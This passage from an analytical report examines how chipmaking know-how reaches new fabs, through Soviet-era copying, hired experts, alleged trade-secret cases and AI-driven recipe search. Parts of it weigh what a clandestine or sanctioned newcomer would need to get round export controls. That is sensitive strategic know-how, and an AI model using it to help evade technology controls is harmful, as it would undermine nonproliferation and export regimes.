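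The missing channels could greatly affect a newcomer's costs. Suppose an established company has made 10 million chips and the rest of the world has made 100 million. If a chip made by another company adds 0.3 times as much experience as one of its own, the established company has the equivalent of 40 million chips' experience. A newcomer that has made only 10,000 chips but learns from others just as freely has the equivalent of about 33 million, so its costs are only about 6% higher. If the newcomer learns nothing from others, it has only its own 10,000 chips' experience, and its costs are about 14 times as high. Neither number is a forecast, because the data include no isolated plants and the formula may not hold at such extremes.

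The data also combine all of a company's plants, so they can't show how much know-how stays in one building. Irwin and Klenow quote conflicting accounts of this. The economist John Tilton wrote in 1971 that much of what chipmakers learn either applies only to one operation or needs the original company's help to transfer. But IBM engineers reported in 1982 that their plants in Germany and the United States quickly adopted each other's improvements by comparing detailed measurements and reviewing problems together, which someone with only copied documents could not do.

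### Missing know-how or other failures?

Documents and samples weren't enough for the Soviet Union and East Germany to make competitive chips. One explanation is that documents can't convey tacit knowledge, and the questions for Toshiba's engineers support it. The other is that these countries also lacked things that have little to do with know-how.

Poor materials caused some failures. In the 1970s a Japanese company built a complete factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire memory, an older technology that stored data in magnetically coated wires. The Soviet Union also received enough documentation to build copies of the factory. According to the CIA, the factory could in theory make 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity. The reported cause was poor Soviet metal, not the Japanese equipment. Ordinary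 start-up trouble may explain some of the shortfall, and the factory did not make chips, but the case shows that a country can have the instructions and machines and still fail.

Planning caused other problems. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, often at the expense of quality, and couldn't easily get different parts or materials when a process changed. Separate institutes designed products that factories sometimes had to redesign before they could make them. Secrecy kept researchers from learning what others had already done. These last two problems are partly about tacit knowledge, which spreads when designers, suppliers and factory engineers talk to each other, so bad organisation can make it harder to acquire.

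Copying may also have deprived engineers of practice. In 1971, the Stasi obtained a prototype machine for doping silicon with charged atoms. It gave the development work to its own agents instead of the industry's engineers. Stokes argues that those engineers missed the chance to gain experience with an important new technology, and that the industry became lazier about development because it could rely on the Stasi for foreign examples.

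Separating know-how from equipment is even harder. Soviet chipmaking improved as Western machines arrived, but those machines contained some of their makers' knowledge. The estimate of a tenfold rise in output assumed both American processes and American equipment, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Other countries in the bloc preferred to buy the two together. Poland obtained a complete chip production line from France, and the CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* predicted that Poland would soon have the most modern chip industry in Eastern Europe.

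The evidence that copied documents were not enough is much stronger than the evidence that tacit knowledge was the main reason. A fair test would need good machines, pure materials and competent management, but no experienced people, and neither country met those conditions. Know-how still matters when everything else is in place, as Intel found at 800 nm. But Intel's new plants caught up in about a year, and most of the Soviet lags were much longer, so other failures probably caused a large part of those lags.

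Neither country relied on documents alone, and both already had chip industries with thousands of engineers, so a true beginner would have less experience to draw on. However, the Soviet Union was copying products that its rivals kept improving, so it could get better every year and still remain five years behind. Such a lag would be a serious problem for someone copying frontier accelerators, but not for someone who only wanted simple chips on an old node.

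## How much do hired experts speed up a new fab?

Experienced people can probably save a new fab years, because they bring much of the practical knowledge that copied documents leave out. Taiwan started production at its first successful chip plant about 21 months after signing a training agreement with an American company. But newcomers who get experts usually also get a licence, good machines and a lot of money, so it is hard to tell how much of their speed comes from the experts.

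### Nine attempts

The table compares nine attempts to move chipmaking know-how into a new company or process. One involves a chipmaking machine rather than a fab. "Alleged" means the claim comes from police or prosecutors.

| Case | What moved | Starting point | Time and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and RCA, 1976 | Licence, documents, training for over 30 engineers, matching machines | New institute, with recruits from packaging plants and failed chip companies | Production in about 21 months; yield above 70%, by most accounts within another two to six months |
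| Samsung memory chips, 1983 | Licensed design, training, engineers hired from American companies | Maker of simpler chips | Working 64-kilobit chip in about six months |
| CXMT, 2016 | Licensed documents; alleged transfer of Samsung engineers and process notes | New company | Memory chips in production after about three years |
| SMIC's 14 nm process, 2017 | A senior research leader | Large chipmaker, already at 28 nm | Yield said to have risen from 3% to 95% in 298 days; volume production after two years |
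| HSMC, 2017 | Dozens of TSMC veterans | New company | Collapsed after about three years without making chips |
| Chinese EUV machine, about 2019 | Former ASML engineers, second-hand parts | State research institutes and Huawei | Produced EUV light after about six years; no working chips by December 2025 |
| Chengdu Gaozhen, 2020 | Alleged transfer of Samsung engineers and process data | New company | Test wafers in 15 months, according to police |
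| Rapidus, 2022 | IBM's 2 nm technology, training and on-site support | New company with experienced staff | Working transistors in 2025; reportedly no working memory cells by November 2026 |
| Terafab, 2026 | Planned licence for Intel's 14A, hired Intel staff | No chip plant | Ordering machines |

These times have different end points. A company can make one working chip long before it has a steady yield, and only Taiwan and SMIC have published yields.

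### What Taiwan learned at RCA

In March 1976 Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a government-funded laboratory, signed a contract with RCA, an American electronics company. ITRI sent more than 30 young engineers to RCA's American sites, 19 of them in the first group (Huang 2024, *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan*). According to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*, the engineers split up to study chip design in New Jersey, process improvement in Ohio, quality checks in California and equipment management in Florida.

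Ding-Hua Hu, who directed the project, described the training in an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2012). Each trainee followed an experienced RCA employee around the plant and then worked alone. For a while the Taiwanese engineers ran the night shifts by themselves. The training totaled over 300 person-months, or about ten months each for 30 people. They could make their beginners' mistakes in a plant that already worked, where a bad result was more likely to come from their own error than from a flaw in the process.

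ITRI also chose an easy target. It licensed a 7,500 nm process, when the leading edge was about 3,000 nm, and used it to make simple chips for electronic watches. According to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?*, the engineer who proposed the project had expected that establishing the technology would take four years and $10 million. The plant started production at the end of 1977. Hu put the whole budget at about $12 million, of which RCA received about $3 million.

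Accounts of the yield differ. Hu said that RCA thought 80% was achievable, and that the Taiwanese plant beat this within two months. Asterisk gives a yield of 70% within six months, compared with 50% at RCA's own plants. Chintay Shih, the first plant manager, told Taiwan Today that the plant overtook RCA's "in a few years". These accounts may refer to different products or dates, but they agree that the Taiwanese plant eventually did better than RCA's. If the dies were the same size and all losses came from random defects, a yield of 70% instead of 50% would mean about half as many defects per die.

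RCA had guaranteed much less than 80%. In another interview for the Computer History Museum, the interviewer put the guarantee at 17% and asked Robert Tsao, one of the trainees, why the plant did so much better. Tsao credited new equipment, a low initial target and the quality of the staff. A supplier has good reason to promise less than it expects, so the 17% isn't a fair estimate of what Taiwan would have achieved without training.

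Hu credited discipline, because when everyone followed the same written procedure, mistakes recurred and engineers could correct them. This fits the earlier point about noise, since a fab with less random variation can learn more from each batch of wafers. Asterisk also suggests that ITRI probably followed RCA's process more carefully than RCA did, but notes that nobody seems to have documented the improvements.

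Even with trained people and full documents, RCA would not guarantee any yield unless ITRI bought the same machines RCA used. This requirement conflicted with Taiwan's public bidding rules, and Tsao had to leave the training after two months to find a way around them. Like Intel with its policy of exact copying, RCA did not expect its know-how to work equally well on different equipment.

RCA's experts didn't know everything either, so a newcomer who hired only from RCA would still have had gaps. Hu said that RCA didn't teach ITRI to make photomasks, the patterned plates that lithography machines shine light through, so ITRI learned this from a different American company. ITRI also sent two people to Hewlett-Packard to study quality and reliability, and others to learn about testing equipment.

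The trainees had some relevant background. Some had worked for two failed Taiwanese chip companies, and others came from assembly plants owned by Texas Instruments, Philips and other foreign companies. Hu thought these recruits already knew how to run a world-class factory and lacked only the process know-how. The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* reports that some also had doctorates from American universities. Training this group for ten months is very different from training people who have never worked in a factory.

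### Samsung's shortcut into memory

Samsung had made simpler chips for almost a decade when it decided in 1983 to produce memory chips. It licensed a 64-kilobit design from the American company Micron, sent engineers there for training, and hired Korean engineers who had worked for American chipmakers. In December it announced a working chip, about six months after starting development. Samsung said this had cut its lag behind the leading companies from about ten years to four. It began volume production in 1984.

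East Germany was working on 64-kilobit chips at about the same time, with stolen documents and much less outside help. In 1985, its chips were probably about twice as expensive as South Korean ones. Hired experts may explain part of that gap, but Samsung could also buy foreign machines openly, get their makers to repair them, and sell its chips around the world.

Samsung's six months also covers the time to its first working chip, which used a design Micron had already proved. Samsung still had to raise its yield and lower its costs afterwards.

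### Rapidus and Terafab

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government support, is trying to go straight to 2 nm, although Japan's chipmakers had stopped developing advanced processes for logic chips, which do the computing, at around 40 nm. Rapidus licensed its technology from IBM and sent about 150 engineers to work at IBM's research site in New York State. IBM has since brought some of its support to Japan. In October it opened an office in Chitose, where Rapidus has its plant, according to *IBM otwiera nowe biuro w Japonii zacieśniając współpracę przy wdrożeniu litografii 2nm* (Wedelek, 2026).

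This looks like the RCA agreement, except that RCA taught a process it used every day in its own factories. IBM supplies know-how but doesn't manufacture the chips itself, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2027-ben indul a japán 2 nanométeres chipgyártás* (2026). IBM's researchers can explain how the transistor works and how to build one, but they have much less experience of making millions of wafers with it, so Rapidus has to find out for itself what goes wrong in volume production.

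Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025 and said in November 2026 that it still aimed to begin mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). By July 2026, its EUV lithography was running and it had a 2 nm prototype, but no customer had committed to buying in volume (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026).

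However, the 2027 target is in doubt. Shilov (2026) wrote in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the company had made functioning transistors but was reportedly having trouble combining them into working SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. An SRAM cell usually needs six transistors, so a one-megabit block needs about six million. If one transistor in a million is faulty, the block will have about six bad ones. Chipmakers can bypass a few of these with spare cells, but they still need a process that makes millions of nearly identical transistors side by side, and a handful of good transistors doesn't show that a fab has one.

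On 3 December 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that Rapidus had delayed full-scale production of its high-end AI chips until fiscal 2028 or later. The company still plans to start making standard 2 nm chips between October 2027 and March 2028 (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*). An executive blamed growing customer demands, and the high-end version needs a more complicated design kit, so the delay may have little to do with yield. If Rapidus keeps to its plan for standard chips, it will reach mass production more than five years after its founding, with the help of a licence, expert teachers and some of the best machines available.

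Terafab is at a much earlier stage. It is a joint venture between Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX to make their own chips in Texas. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) calls it a $16.8 billion bet. In July, Tesla hired Gary Jiang, who had spent 17 years at Intel and been responsible for starting up fabs, according to *Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups* (Shilov, 2026).

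Intel also plans to license its 14A process to the venture. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, confirmed this in October and said that Musk's team would build and run the plant, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). TSMC was in talks to help build and maintain the plant in return for renting some of its capacity, but would not license its own process. Musk rejected rumours that TSMC would take over the project (Shilov, 2026, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*).

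So far, Terafab's biggest known problem is getting machines. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reported that Terafab's buyers had asked some Japanese suppliers to deliver within months. *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker* (Prior, 2026) reported that by 2 December, late delivery of critical equipment had led Tesla to consider Intel as a backup chipmaker. Jiang's experience might help Terafab choose and install machines, but it can't make suppliers build them faster.

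Terafab therefore provides no evidence yet about learning speed. When it starts, it may have to copy a process that keeps changing, because Intel is still developing 14A. Intel's own new plants had an easier task, because they copied a process that already worked.

### Can one expert turn a fab around?

The most famous individual case is Liang Mong-song, a former research leader at TSMC who later moved to Samsung. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year, to protect TSMC's trade secrets. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

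According to a widely repeated account, Liang then raised the yield of SMIC's 14 nm process from 3% to 95% in 298 days. In a resignation letter that appeared in Chinese media in December 2020, Liang wrote that SMIC had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, which would normally take a company at least ten. Liang, who ended up staying, wrote the letter during a dispute with the board about a senior appointment and so had good reason to stress these achievements.

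The yield figures are hard to interpret without a die size. If random defects caused all the losses, defect density would have had to fall about 68-fold, or by 35% a month. That is about twice as fast as Intel's most ambitious target for 14A. More likely, a few systematic faults kept the original yield low, and fixing them saved most of the dies at once. An experienced leader could be especially valuable then, because someone who has seen a fault before can recognise it without running dozens of experiments. The 95% could also refer to a small test chip instead of a product.

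SMIC didn't begin volume production at 14 nm until late 2019, about two years after Liang arrived. It already had working plants and thousands of experienced staff, and in his letter Liang credited the results to more than 2,000 engineers. So the case suggests that one person can greatly speed up a team that already knows how to run a fab, but not that the same person could replace the team.

### The South Korean cases

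South Korean investigators have described two cases in which a new Chinese company allegedly got both people and process data from Samsung.

Seoul police said that the memory chip company Chengdu Gaozhen made test wafers in April 2022, after only 15 months, and that companies usually need at least four or five years to get this far with a new generation. Choi Jin-seog, a former executive at Samsung and SK Hynix, had founded the company with backing from the city of Chengdu. Police alleged that it used Samsung's technology for 20 nm-class memory, and in September 2024 they announced the arrest of Choi and a former Samsung researcher. Choi had denied wrongdoing in an earlier case about plans for another plant.

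If the police are right, Chengdu Gaozhen was three or four times as fast as usual. But the usual time is for companies that invent a process, and a company copying an old one should be faster even without stolen data. Test wafers also don't need a good yield, and Chengdu Gaozhen had not reached mass production.

The other case involves CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of DRAM. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to the company. In December, prosecutors charged another ten people over more advanced memory technology. They alleged that a Samsung researcher had copied details of hundreds of process steps by hand before joining CXMT, and that CXMT engineers then adapted the process to their own machines.

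If this is true, even detailed notes on a complete process were not enough, and CXMT also needed people who could understand them and change the settings for different equipment. That matches RCA's refusal to guarantee its yields on other machines. But CXMT also had legal sources of know-how. It has said that it obtained a large archive of technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, so we can't tell how much time the alleged leaks saved. Prosecutors also have an incentive to describe stolen technology as valuable.

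### An EUV machine built by ASML veterans

Hired experts have also helped China with EUV lithography machines, the hardest equipment for newcomers to advanced chipmaking to get. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), citing anonymous sources, reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. It was reportedly working by early 2025 and produced EUV light, but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

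ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and took until 2019 to reach commercial chips. If the Chinese project meets either date, it will have gone from a prototype to working chips in three to five years. The two periods are not quite comparable, because commercial production is harder than making some working chips. The Chinese team also knows that the machine is possible and has parts from older ASML machines to study.

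Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Even with their help, the team failed to match the size of ASML's machines and made the prototype many times larger to get more power. It is still crude, and it lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers struggled to get optical systems like those made by the German company Zeiss. A career ASML engineer may know exactly what a mirror has to do but not how Zeiss polishes it.

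The project also tries to give beginners practical knowledge. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while a camera above each desk records their work. They get a bonus when they successfully reassemble one. The recordings could preserve some of the skill that only the workers would otherwise have, though video is less useful for showing why someone made a particular adjustment.

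### How many people, and which kinds?

No single expert knows a whole process flow. A fab needs people who understand 12 specialities: lithography, etching, deposition, doping, polishing, cleaning, measurement, machine maintenance, gas and water supplies, process integration, electrical testing and failure analysis. Experienced people often know more than one, and a simple old process may not need them all.

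If each recruit knew only one speciality and a newcomer could choose freely, 12 recruits would cover the list. If the newcomer had to take whoever was willing to come, and each recruit was equally likely to know any of the 12 specialities, covering them all would take about 37 recruits on average, because most later recruits would duplicate knowledge the team already had. Recruiting in secret would make it even harder to choose.

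ITRI's programme was about this size, with over 30 trainees in four functional groups, and it still needed outside help with masks and quality. Hu recalled recruiting 40 to 60 people at first, while a separate group supervised the construction. So a few dozen well-chosen people may be enough to start making simple chips, if they have a proven process and helpful suppliers. Kemp thought a basic centrifuge plant would need a similar number of staff. Developing frontier processes involves far more people. SMIC had more than 2,000 engineers working on its new processes, and Reuters' sources said that thousands were involved in China's wider effort to develop EUV.

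The mix of experts probably matters as much as the number. A research leader such as Liang can decide which problems to work on, but may not have repaired a machine for decades. Technicians can tell when a chamber has stabilized after a repair, but may not know how its condition affects a transistor 100 steps later. Process integration engineers connect the two kinds of knowledge because their job is to follow wafers through the whole flow. If a new fab had only a few of them, its other specialists might each get their own step right and still produce chips that didn't work.

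Machine makers employ another kind of expert, the field engineers who install and repair their equipment. These engineers visit many fabs and see the same fault in different places. A company that buys new machines normally gets their help with the purchase, but a second-hand buyer might have to hire such engineers separately.

Experts on old nodes should be easier to find, because many companies have run those nodes and some of their engineers have retired. An engineer who spent the 1990s raising yields at 350 nm would know little about a 2 nm transistor, but might be the right person for a simple chip. Far fewer people know the newest processes, and most of them still work for a handful of companies. China reportedly had to offer signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) or more to attract semiconductor experts from abroad.

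### Failures despite good people

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), founded in 2017, promised to make 14 nm and then 7 nm chips, with planned investment of 128 billion yuan (almost $20 billion). It hired Chiang Shang-yi, another former head of research at TSMC, to be its chief executive, and it also hired dozens of other TSMC veterans. In July 2020, local officials disclosed that the project was badly short of money. Chiang had already left and later described the experience as a nightmare. The local government took over, and HSMC dismissed its staff in 2021.

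Missing process know-how doesn't seem to have caused HSMC's failure. The founders had little or no experience in the chip industry, much of the promised money never arrived, and the company had pledged its most important lithography machine as collateral for a bank loan. HSMC closed before its experts had a complete production line, so nobody knows what yield they would have reached.

Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory start-up, also had the people in place but failed for a different reason, the loss of its equipment and support. Its process was to come from UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that had hired engineers from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. In October 2018 the United States restricted exports to Jinhua, and American machine makers withdrew their staff from the plant before it reached mass production. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to receiving one of Micron's trade secrets, but an American judge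 acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

Taiwan's early chip companies come closer to a test of expert training. Hu said that Fine Products Microelectronics and Taiwan Microdevices both did badly but trained some excellent people, several of whom later succeeded in the RCA project. But Hu described the earlier failures as commercial, and ITRI also had a government budget and better machines, so RCA's training was not the only thing that changed.

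### The attempts nobody hears about

Historians write about TSMC and Samsung because those companies became important. A small group that hires a few retired engineers, fails to make a working chip and gives up is unlikely to leave any public record. Historians mention Taiwan's two failed companies mostly because their former staff later succeeded.

If failures are less likely to become public than successes, hiring experts could look much more effective than it is. Suppose that 20 newcomers hire experts and only five succeed. If all five successes become known but only a fifth of the failures do, the public record will contain five successes and three failures, an apparent success rate of 63% instead of the real 25%. Criminal cases have a similar bias, since prosecutors are more likely to pursue a leak when it seems to have helped a competitor. But a clandestine fab that succeeded would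 try hard to stay hidden, so some successes may be missing too.

The known cases also have too much in common. Nearly all the newcomers had a government or a very large company behind them, and the ones that made chips had bought most of their machines from established suppliers. The EUV project is a partial exception because it had to salvage restricted parts, but it had thousands of engineers and enormous funding. No well-documented case involves a small group with a few hired experts, second-hand machines and no help from suppliers, which is the situation many clandestine newcomers would face.

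## Can AI find recipes and trace faults without experienced engineers?

In tests, AI systems have found good settings for single process steps in about as many experiments as experts need, and sometimes fewer. But most of these tests used simulators, and none covered a whole process flow. Tracing faults with AI is harder for a newcomer to chipmaking, because it often depends on records that only a working plant has.

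### The etching game

Some of the clearest evidence predates today's language models and comes from Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) turned the search for a recipe into a game so that engineers and algorithms could compete on the same problem.

The task was to etch a deep hole, about 200 nm wide, through a film of silicon dioxide. For each recipe, players chose 11 settings, such as pressure, gas flows and wafer temperature. A simulator then returned six measurements and a cross-section image of the hole, and a player won when all six met their targets. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, based on the actual costs of wafers, measurements and machine time. A random recipe had about a 1 in 33,000 chance of succeeding.

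Six engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. The best, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000, and the senior engineers generally spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. Everyone improved quickly at first, then slowed because they struggled to get all six measurements right at once.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching when every experiment is expensive. Each algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to estimate how far any untried recipe would miss the target and how uncertain that estimate is. It then tries the most promising recipe, adds the result to its data and fits the model again.

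The algorithm has to account for uncertainty when it picks the most promising recipe, or it would never explore. The version that did best in the game subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted miss and picks the recipe with the lowest score. Suppose a recipe close to an earlier success has a predicted miss of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, while one in an unexplored region has a predicted miss of 12 and an uncertainty of 4. If the algorithm subtracts twice the uncertainty, the scores are 8 and 4, so it tries the unexplored recipe. As results come in, the uncertainties shrink and the algorithm increasingly refines recipes that already work.

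These algorithms started with no information about etching. Each run began with 32 random recipes and then tried one recipe at a time. Kanarik and colleagues ran three versions of the method 100 times each, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. They let one of the losing runs continue, and it eventually reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

The budget explains much of this failure. If the 32 random recipes counted as one batch, they cost $33,000, and the rest of the expert's $105,000 would have paid for only 36 more. Those 68 results are very little data for a problem with 11 settings. Chess and Go programs can learn from huge numbers of games that cost almost nothing, but a fab has to pay for every result.

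### When should the expert hand over?

The researchers then let the expert start and the algorithm finish. At one of five points in the game, the expert handed over all the results so far and a narrower range for each setting. As the expert contributed more, the total cost fell and then rose.

When the expert handed over too early (the left of the V), the algorithm wasted experiments, and at the earliest handover fewer than half the runs beat the expert working alone. On the right of the V, the handover came too late, after the expert had paid for a lot of slow fine-tuning that the algorithm could have done more cheaply. At the best point in between, the best algorithm cut the median total cost to $52,000, about half of what the expert spent alone.

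The expert helped partly by narrowing the ranges to search. Within the narrower ranges, a random recipe had a 0.27% chance of success, 90 times the original chance. An engineer may have learned those ranges over years of practice, but once known, they are easy to write down.

The V may look different for other tasks. Kanarik and colleagues expected its right side to disappear if the targets were looser, because the algorithm would have less fine-tuning to take over. A newcomer making simple chips with generous tolerances might therefore save little by using such an algorithm, and would mostly need to know where to start. The researchers expected the opposite for jobs such as matching chambers or moving a recipe to another machine, where the starting recipe is already close, so such an algorithm could help a newcomer who already had a nearly working recipe.

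The game was also easier than a real fab because the simulator gave almost the same answer each time, with differences of about 2 nm, whereas real wafers and machines vary for many reasons. The researchers chose a simulator partly because that variation would have made the results hard to interpret. It would slow down both engineers and algorithms, and we can't tell from the game which it would slow more.

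A later method seems to have done far better at the same kind of task. Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, reported finding a suitable etching recipe in five rounds, compared with at least 20 for the combination of expert and algorithm and 84 for a senior engineer. Their method first trains a neural network to imitate the etching machine, then trains another to work backwards from the desired hole to a recipe that should produce it.

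The five rounds don't include the examples the method needs to learn how the machine behaves. Gu and colleagues also worked entirely in simulation, and took the figures for the engineer and the combined approach from the 2023 paper instead of rerunning the game. Their result suggests that a good stock of data can replace the expert's opening moves, but a newcomer would first have to get that data.

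### Can a language model supply the missing knowledge?

Language models learn from textbooks and papers, so they start with some of the knowledge that the 2023 algorithms lacked. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested whether this knowledge was enough for them to set up atomic layer deposition, a way of growing very thin films.

The process exposes a wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts with the surface until there is nowhere left for it to react, and then stops. This makes the process "self-limiting", which means that any long enough dose adds the same thickness. The task was to find a dose time for each gas that was long enough to reach this limit but not wastefully long. In the simulated reactor, a simple process grew by the following amount in each cycle:

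growth = G × (1 − exp(−k₁t₁)) × (1 − exp(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − exp(−k₁t₁ − k₂t₂))

Here G is the full growth per cycle, t₁ and t₂ are the two dose times in seconds, and k₁ and k₂ describe how quickly each gas reacts. For the fastest process in the study, with k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 4, doses of 0.2 seconds give only 42% of the full growth. Doses of one second give about 97%, so longer doses add little.

The agents, which used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, had neither the formula nor the reaction speeds. An agent requested a few experiments, received the resulting film growth, and then either requested more or gave its final settings. Across five processes and 200 runs, the agents reported success in every run but one. Growth at their chosen settings was typically 2% below the maximum, though in about a quarter of the runs it was at least 4 or 5% below.

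In most conditions the agents needed 10 to 15 experiments on average, which Yanguas-Gil considers comparable to what human experts need to set up a new process. They needed more when the process was slow and the starting guess was far too short, and usually fewer than ten when the starting guess was two seconds. An earlier algorithm, from the same family as the best one in Lam's game, needed almost ten times as many experiments, though it also had to find two additional durations.

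A little extra knowledge made the agents more efficient. Without a starting guess, an agent using o3 needed 21 experiments on average to set up one of the processes. A one-sentence hint, for example that one of the gases probably had a low vapour pressure, cut this to between 13 and 16. An experienced engineer would often know such a fact already, and a beginner could look it up.

The agents did much worse at noticing when a process was not self-limiting. This happens when some of one gas remains while the other flows, so the film keeps growing for as long as the dose lasts. Although the instructions mentioned this possibility, agents using o3 recognised the problem in only 3 of 10 runs when the extra growth was slow, and in 5 or 6 of 10 when it was faster.

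The slowest extra growth was 3 ångströms a minute (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). A one-second dose would add only 0.05 ångströms to a normal growth of about one ångström per cycle, which is easy to mistake for the end of the curve. A 15-second dose would add a much more obvious 0.75 ångströms. Agents that happened to try long doses usually recognised the problem. Those that stopped early usually missed it, because although they reasoned sensibly about the data they had, they had not asked for the longer doses that would have proved them wrong.

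An engineer who had been misled before might always include one very long dose. It would be easy to instruct an AI to do the same, so the failure may be due more to the sparse instructions in this study than to the limits of AI. Yanguas-Gil kept them sparse on purpose and expects better ones to help. A beginner would find it harder to know which warnings to include for a process they have never seen go wrong.

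The task was also much easier than Lam's, with two settings instead of 11. These results all came from the simulated deposition machine, although Yanguas-Gil has connected similar agents to a real one in separate work.

OpenAI has since released stronger models. *Micius-Flash* (Gao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports test results for several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 88% on a new test of semiconductor knowledge, and the next best model scored 69%. On a test of longer semiconductor tasks, in which models work with databases, files and engineering software, it scored 87%. The researchers' own small, specialised engineering model came second with 62%.

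A model with these scores would probably choose deposition experiments better than o3 did. But the tests involved no wafers, and a question with a reference answer can only test knowledge that somebody has written down. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a model has an experienced engineer's unwritten judgement.

### Correcting the pattern before it prints

Lithography is a different kind of task for AI. Light spreads out as it passes through a photomask, so printed corners are rounded and lines are slightly misplaced. Fabs compensate by distorting the mask pattern in advance, which they call optical proximity correction. The general settings may take only a few dozen lines of code, but the local rules engineers write for patterns that print badly can run to tens of thousands of lines. A new rule may interfere with an old one, and the reasons for the old rule may be in an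 engineer's memory or an old log.

In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a language model, along with process manuals, tools for examining the layout and commercial correction software. The model could run ten trials on each of 20 small areas of a chip. After each trial it noted what had worked and under what conditions, and it consulted these notes before the next trial. The table gives the average of the worst placement errors.

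| Method | Transistor gates (nm) | First layer of wiring (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rules | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Language model with a basic set-up | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| VPEvolve without notes from earlier trials | 8.1 | 16.1 |
| Full VPEvolve | 5.4 | 15.7 |

Bayesian optimisation achieved very little because it could only adjust settings that somebody had listed beforehand, whereas the language models could also write new rules for particular patterns. The notes helped, but most of the improvement remained without them.

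Newer or larger models were not necessarily better at this. The main tests used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. Six other models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also reduced the errors, but none got the error on the gate layer below 7.7 nm. Perhaps the researchers had tuned their system to suit Qwen. The system around the model seems to have mattered at least as much as the model.

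Li and colleagues used no real wafers or fab production records. The layouts came from a public 45 nm design kit, and every trial was a run of the correction software. Such software is only useful if it can predict how a particular lithography machine and resist will print, and engineers normally get that prediction right by measuring test wafers. The experiment treated the software's predictions as correct, so the model never had to deal with a machine that printed differently. A newcomer would have to measure test wafers first, though the simplest chips on the oldest nodes need little correction of this kind.

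### Fitting a simulator to a real machine

AI can also help make a simulator agree with a real machine. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators* (Jia, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a process that digs deep trenches in silicon by repeatedly etching the bottom and coating the walls. The free program ViennaPS can simulate this process, but with its default values it got the depth of the trenches wrong by more than 80%. The researchers had adapted those defaults from a simpler version of the process, which may have made them look worse than they are.

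They then adjusted eight numbers in the simulator, which describe how many particles reach the wafer at each stage, until its results agreed with real trenches they had measured under an electron microscope. On trenches they had not used for this adjustment, the error in depth fell to 2.5% for one recipe and 0.8% for another.

The language model suggested values for the eight numbers, given the errors so far and a description of the physics. After ten rounds, a random search had an error score of 1.86. Adding a statistical model that learned from earlier simulations lowered the score to 0.97, adding the language model instead lowered it to 0.77, and adding both lowered it to 0.40. The language model helped most at the start, when the statistical model had little to learn from. The human expert in Lam's game was also most useful at the start.

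This study used 41 real silicon samples but needed no records from a working fab. About ten samples were enough to calibrate one recipe. With only six, the error on new trenches was about four times as large. Almost anybody who already had an etching machine and a good microscope could afford ten samples.

Jia and colleagues had to repeat the calibration for each recipe, though. They tested the simulator on different trench widths and numbers of cycles within a recipe, but not on different gas flows or powers. The simulator could predict how deep a familiar recipe would etch, which is less useful to a beginner than knowing what an untried recipe would do. The trenches were also several micrometres wide, much wider than any feature of a modern transistor.

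### A rule that people could follow

An optimisation algorithm normally produces a good recipe without explaining why it works. The engineers in Lam's game changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes so that they could understand the result, whereas the algorithms changed many at once. A plant that relies on such an algorithm may get a working recipe without its staff learning anything from it.

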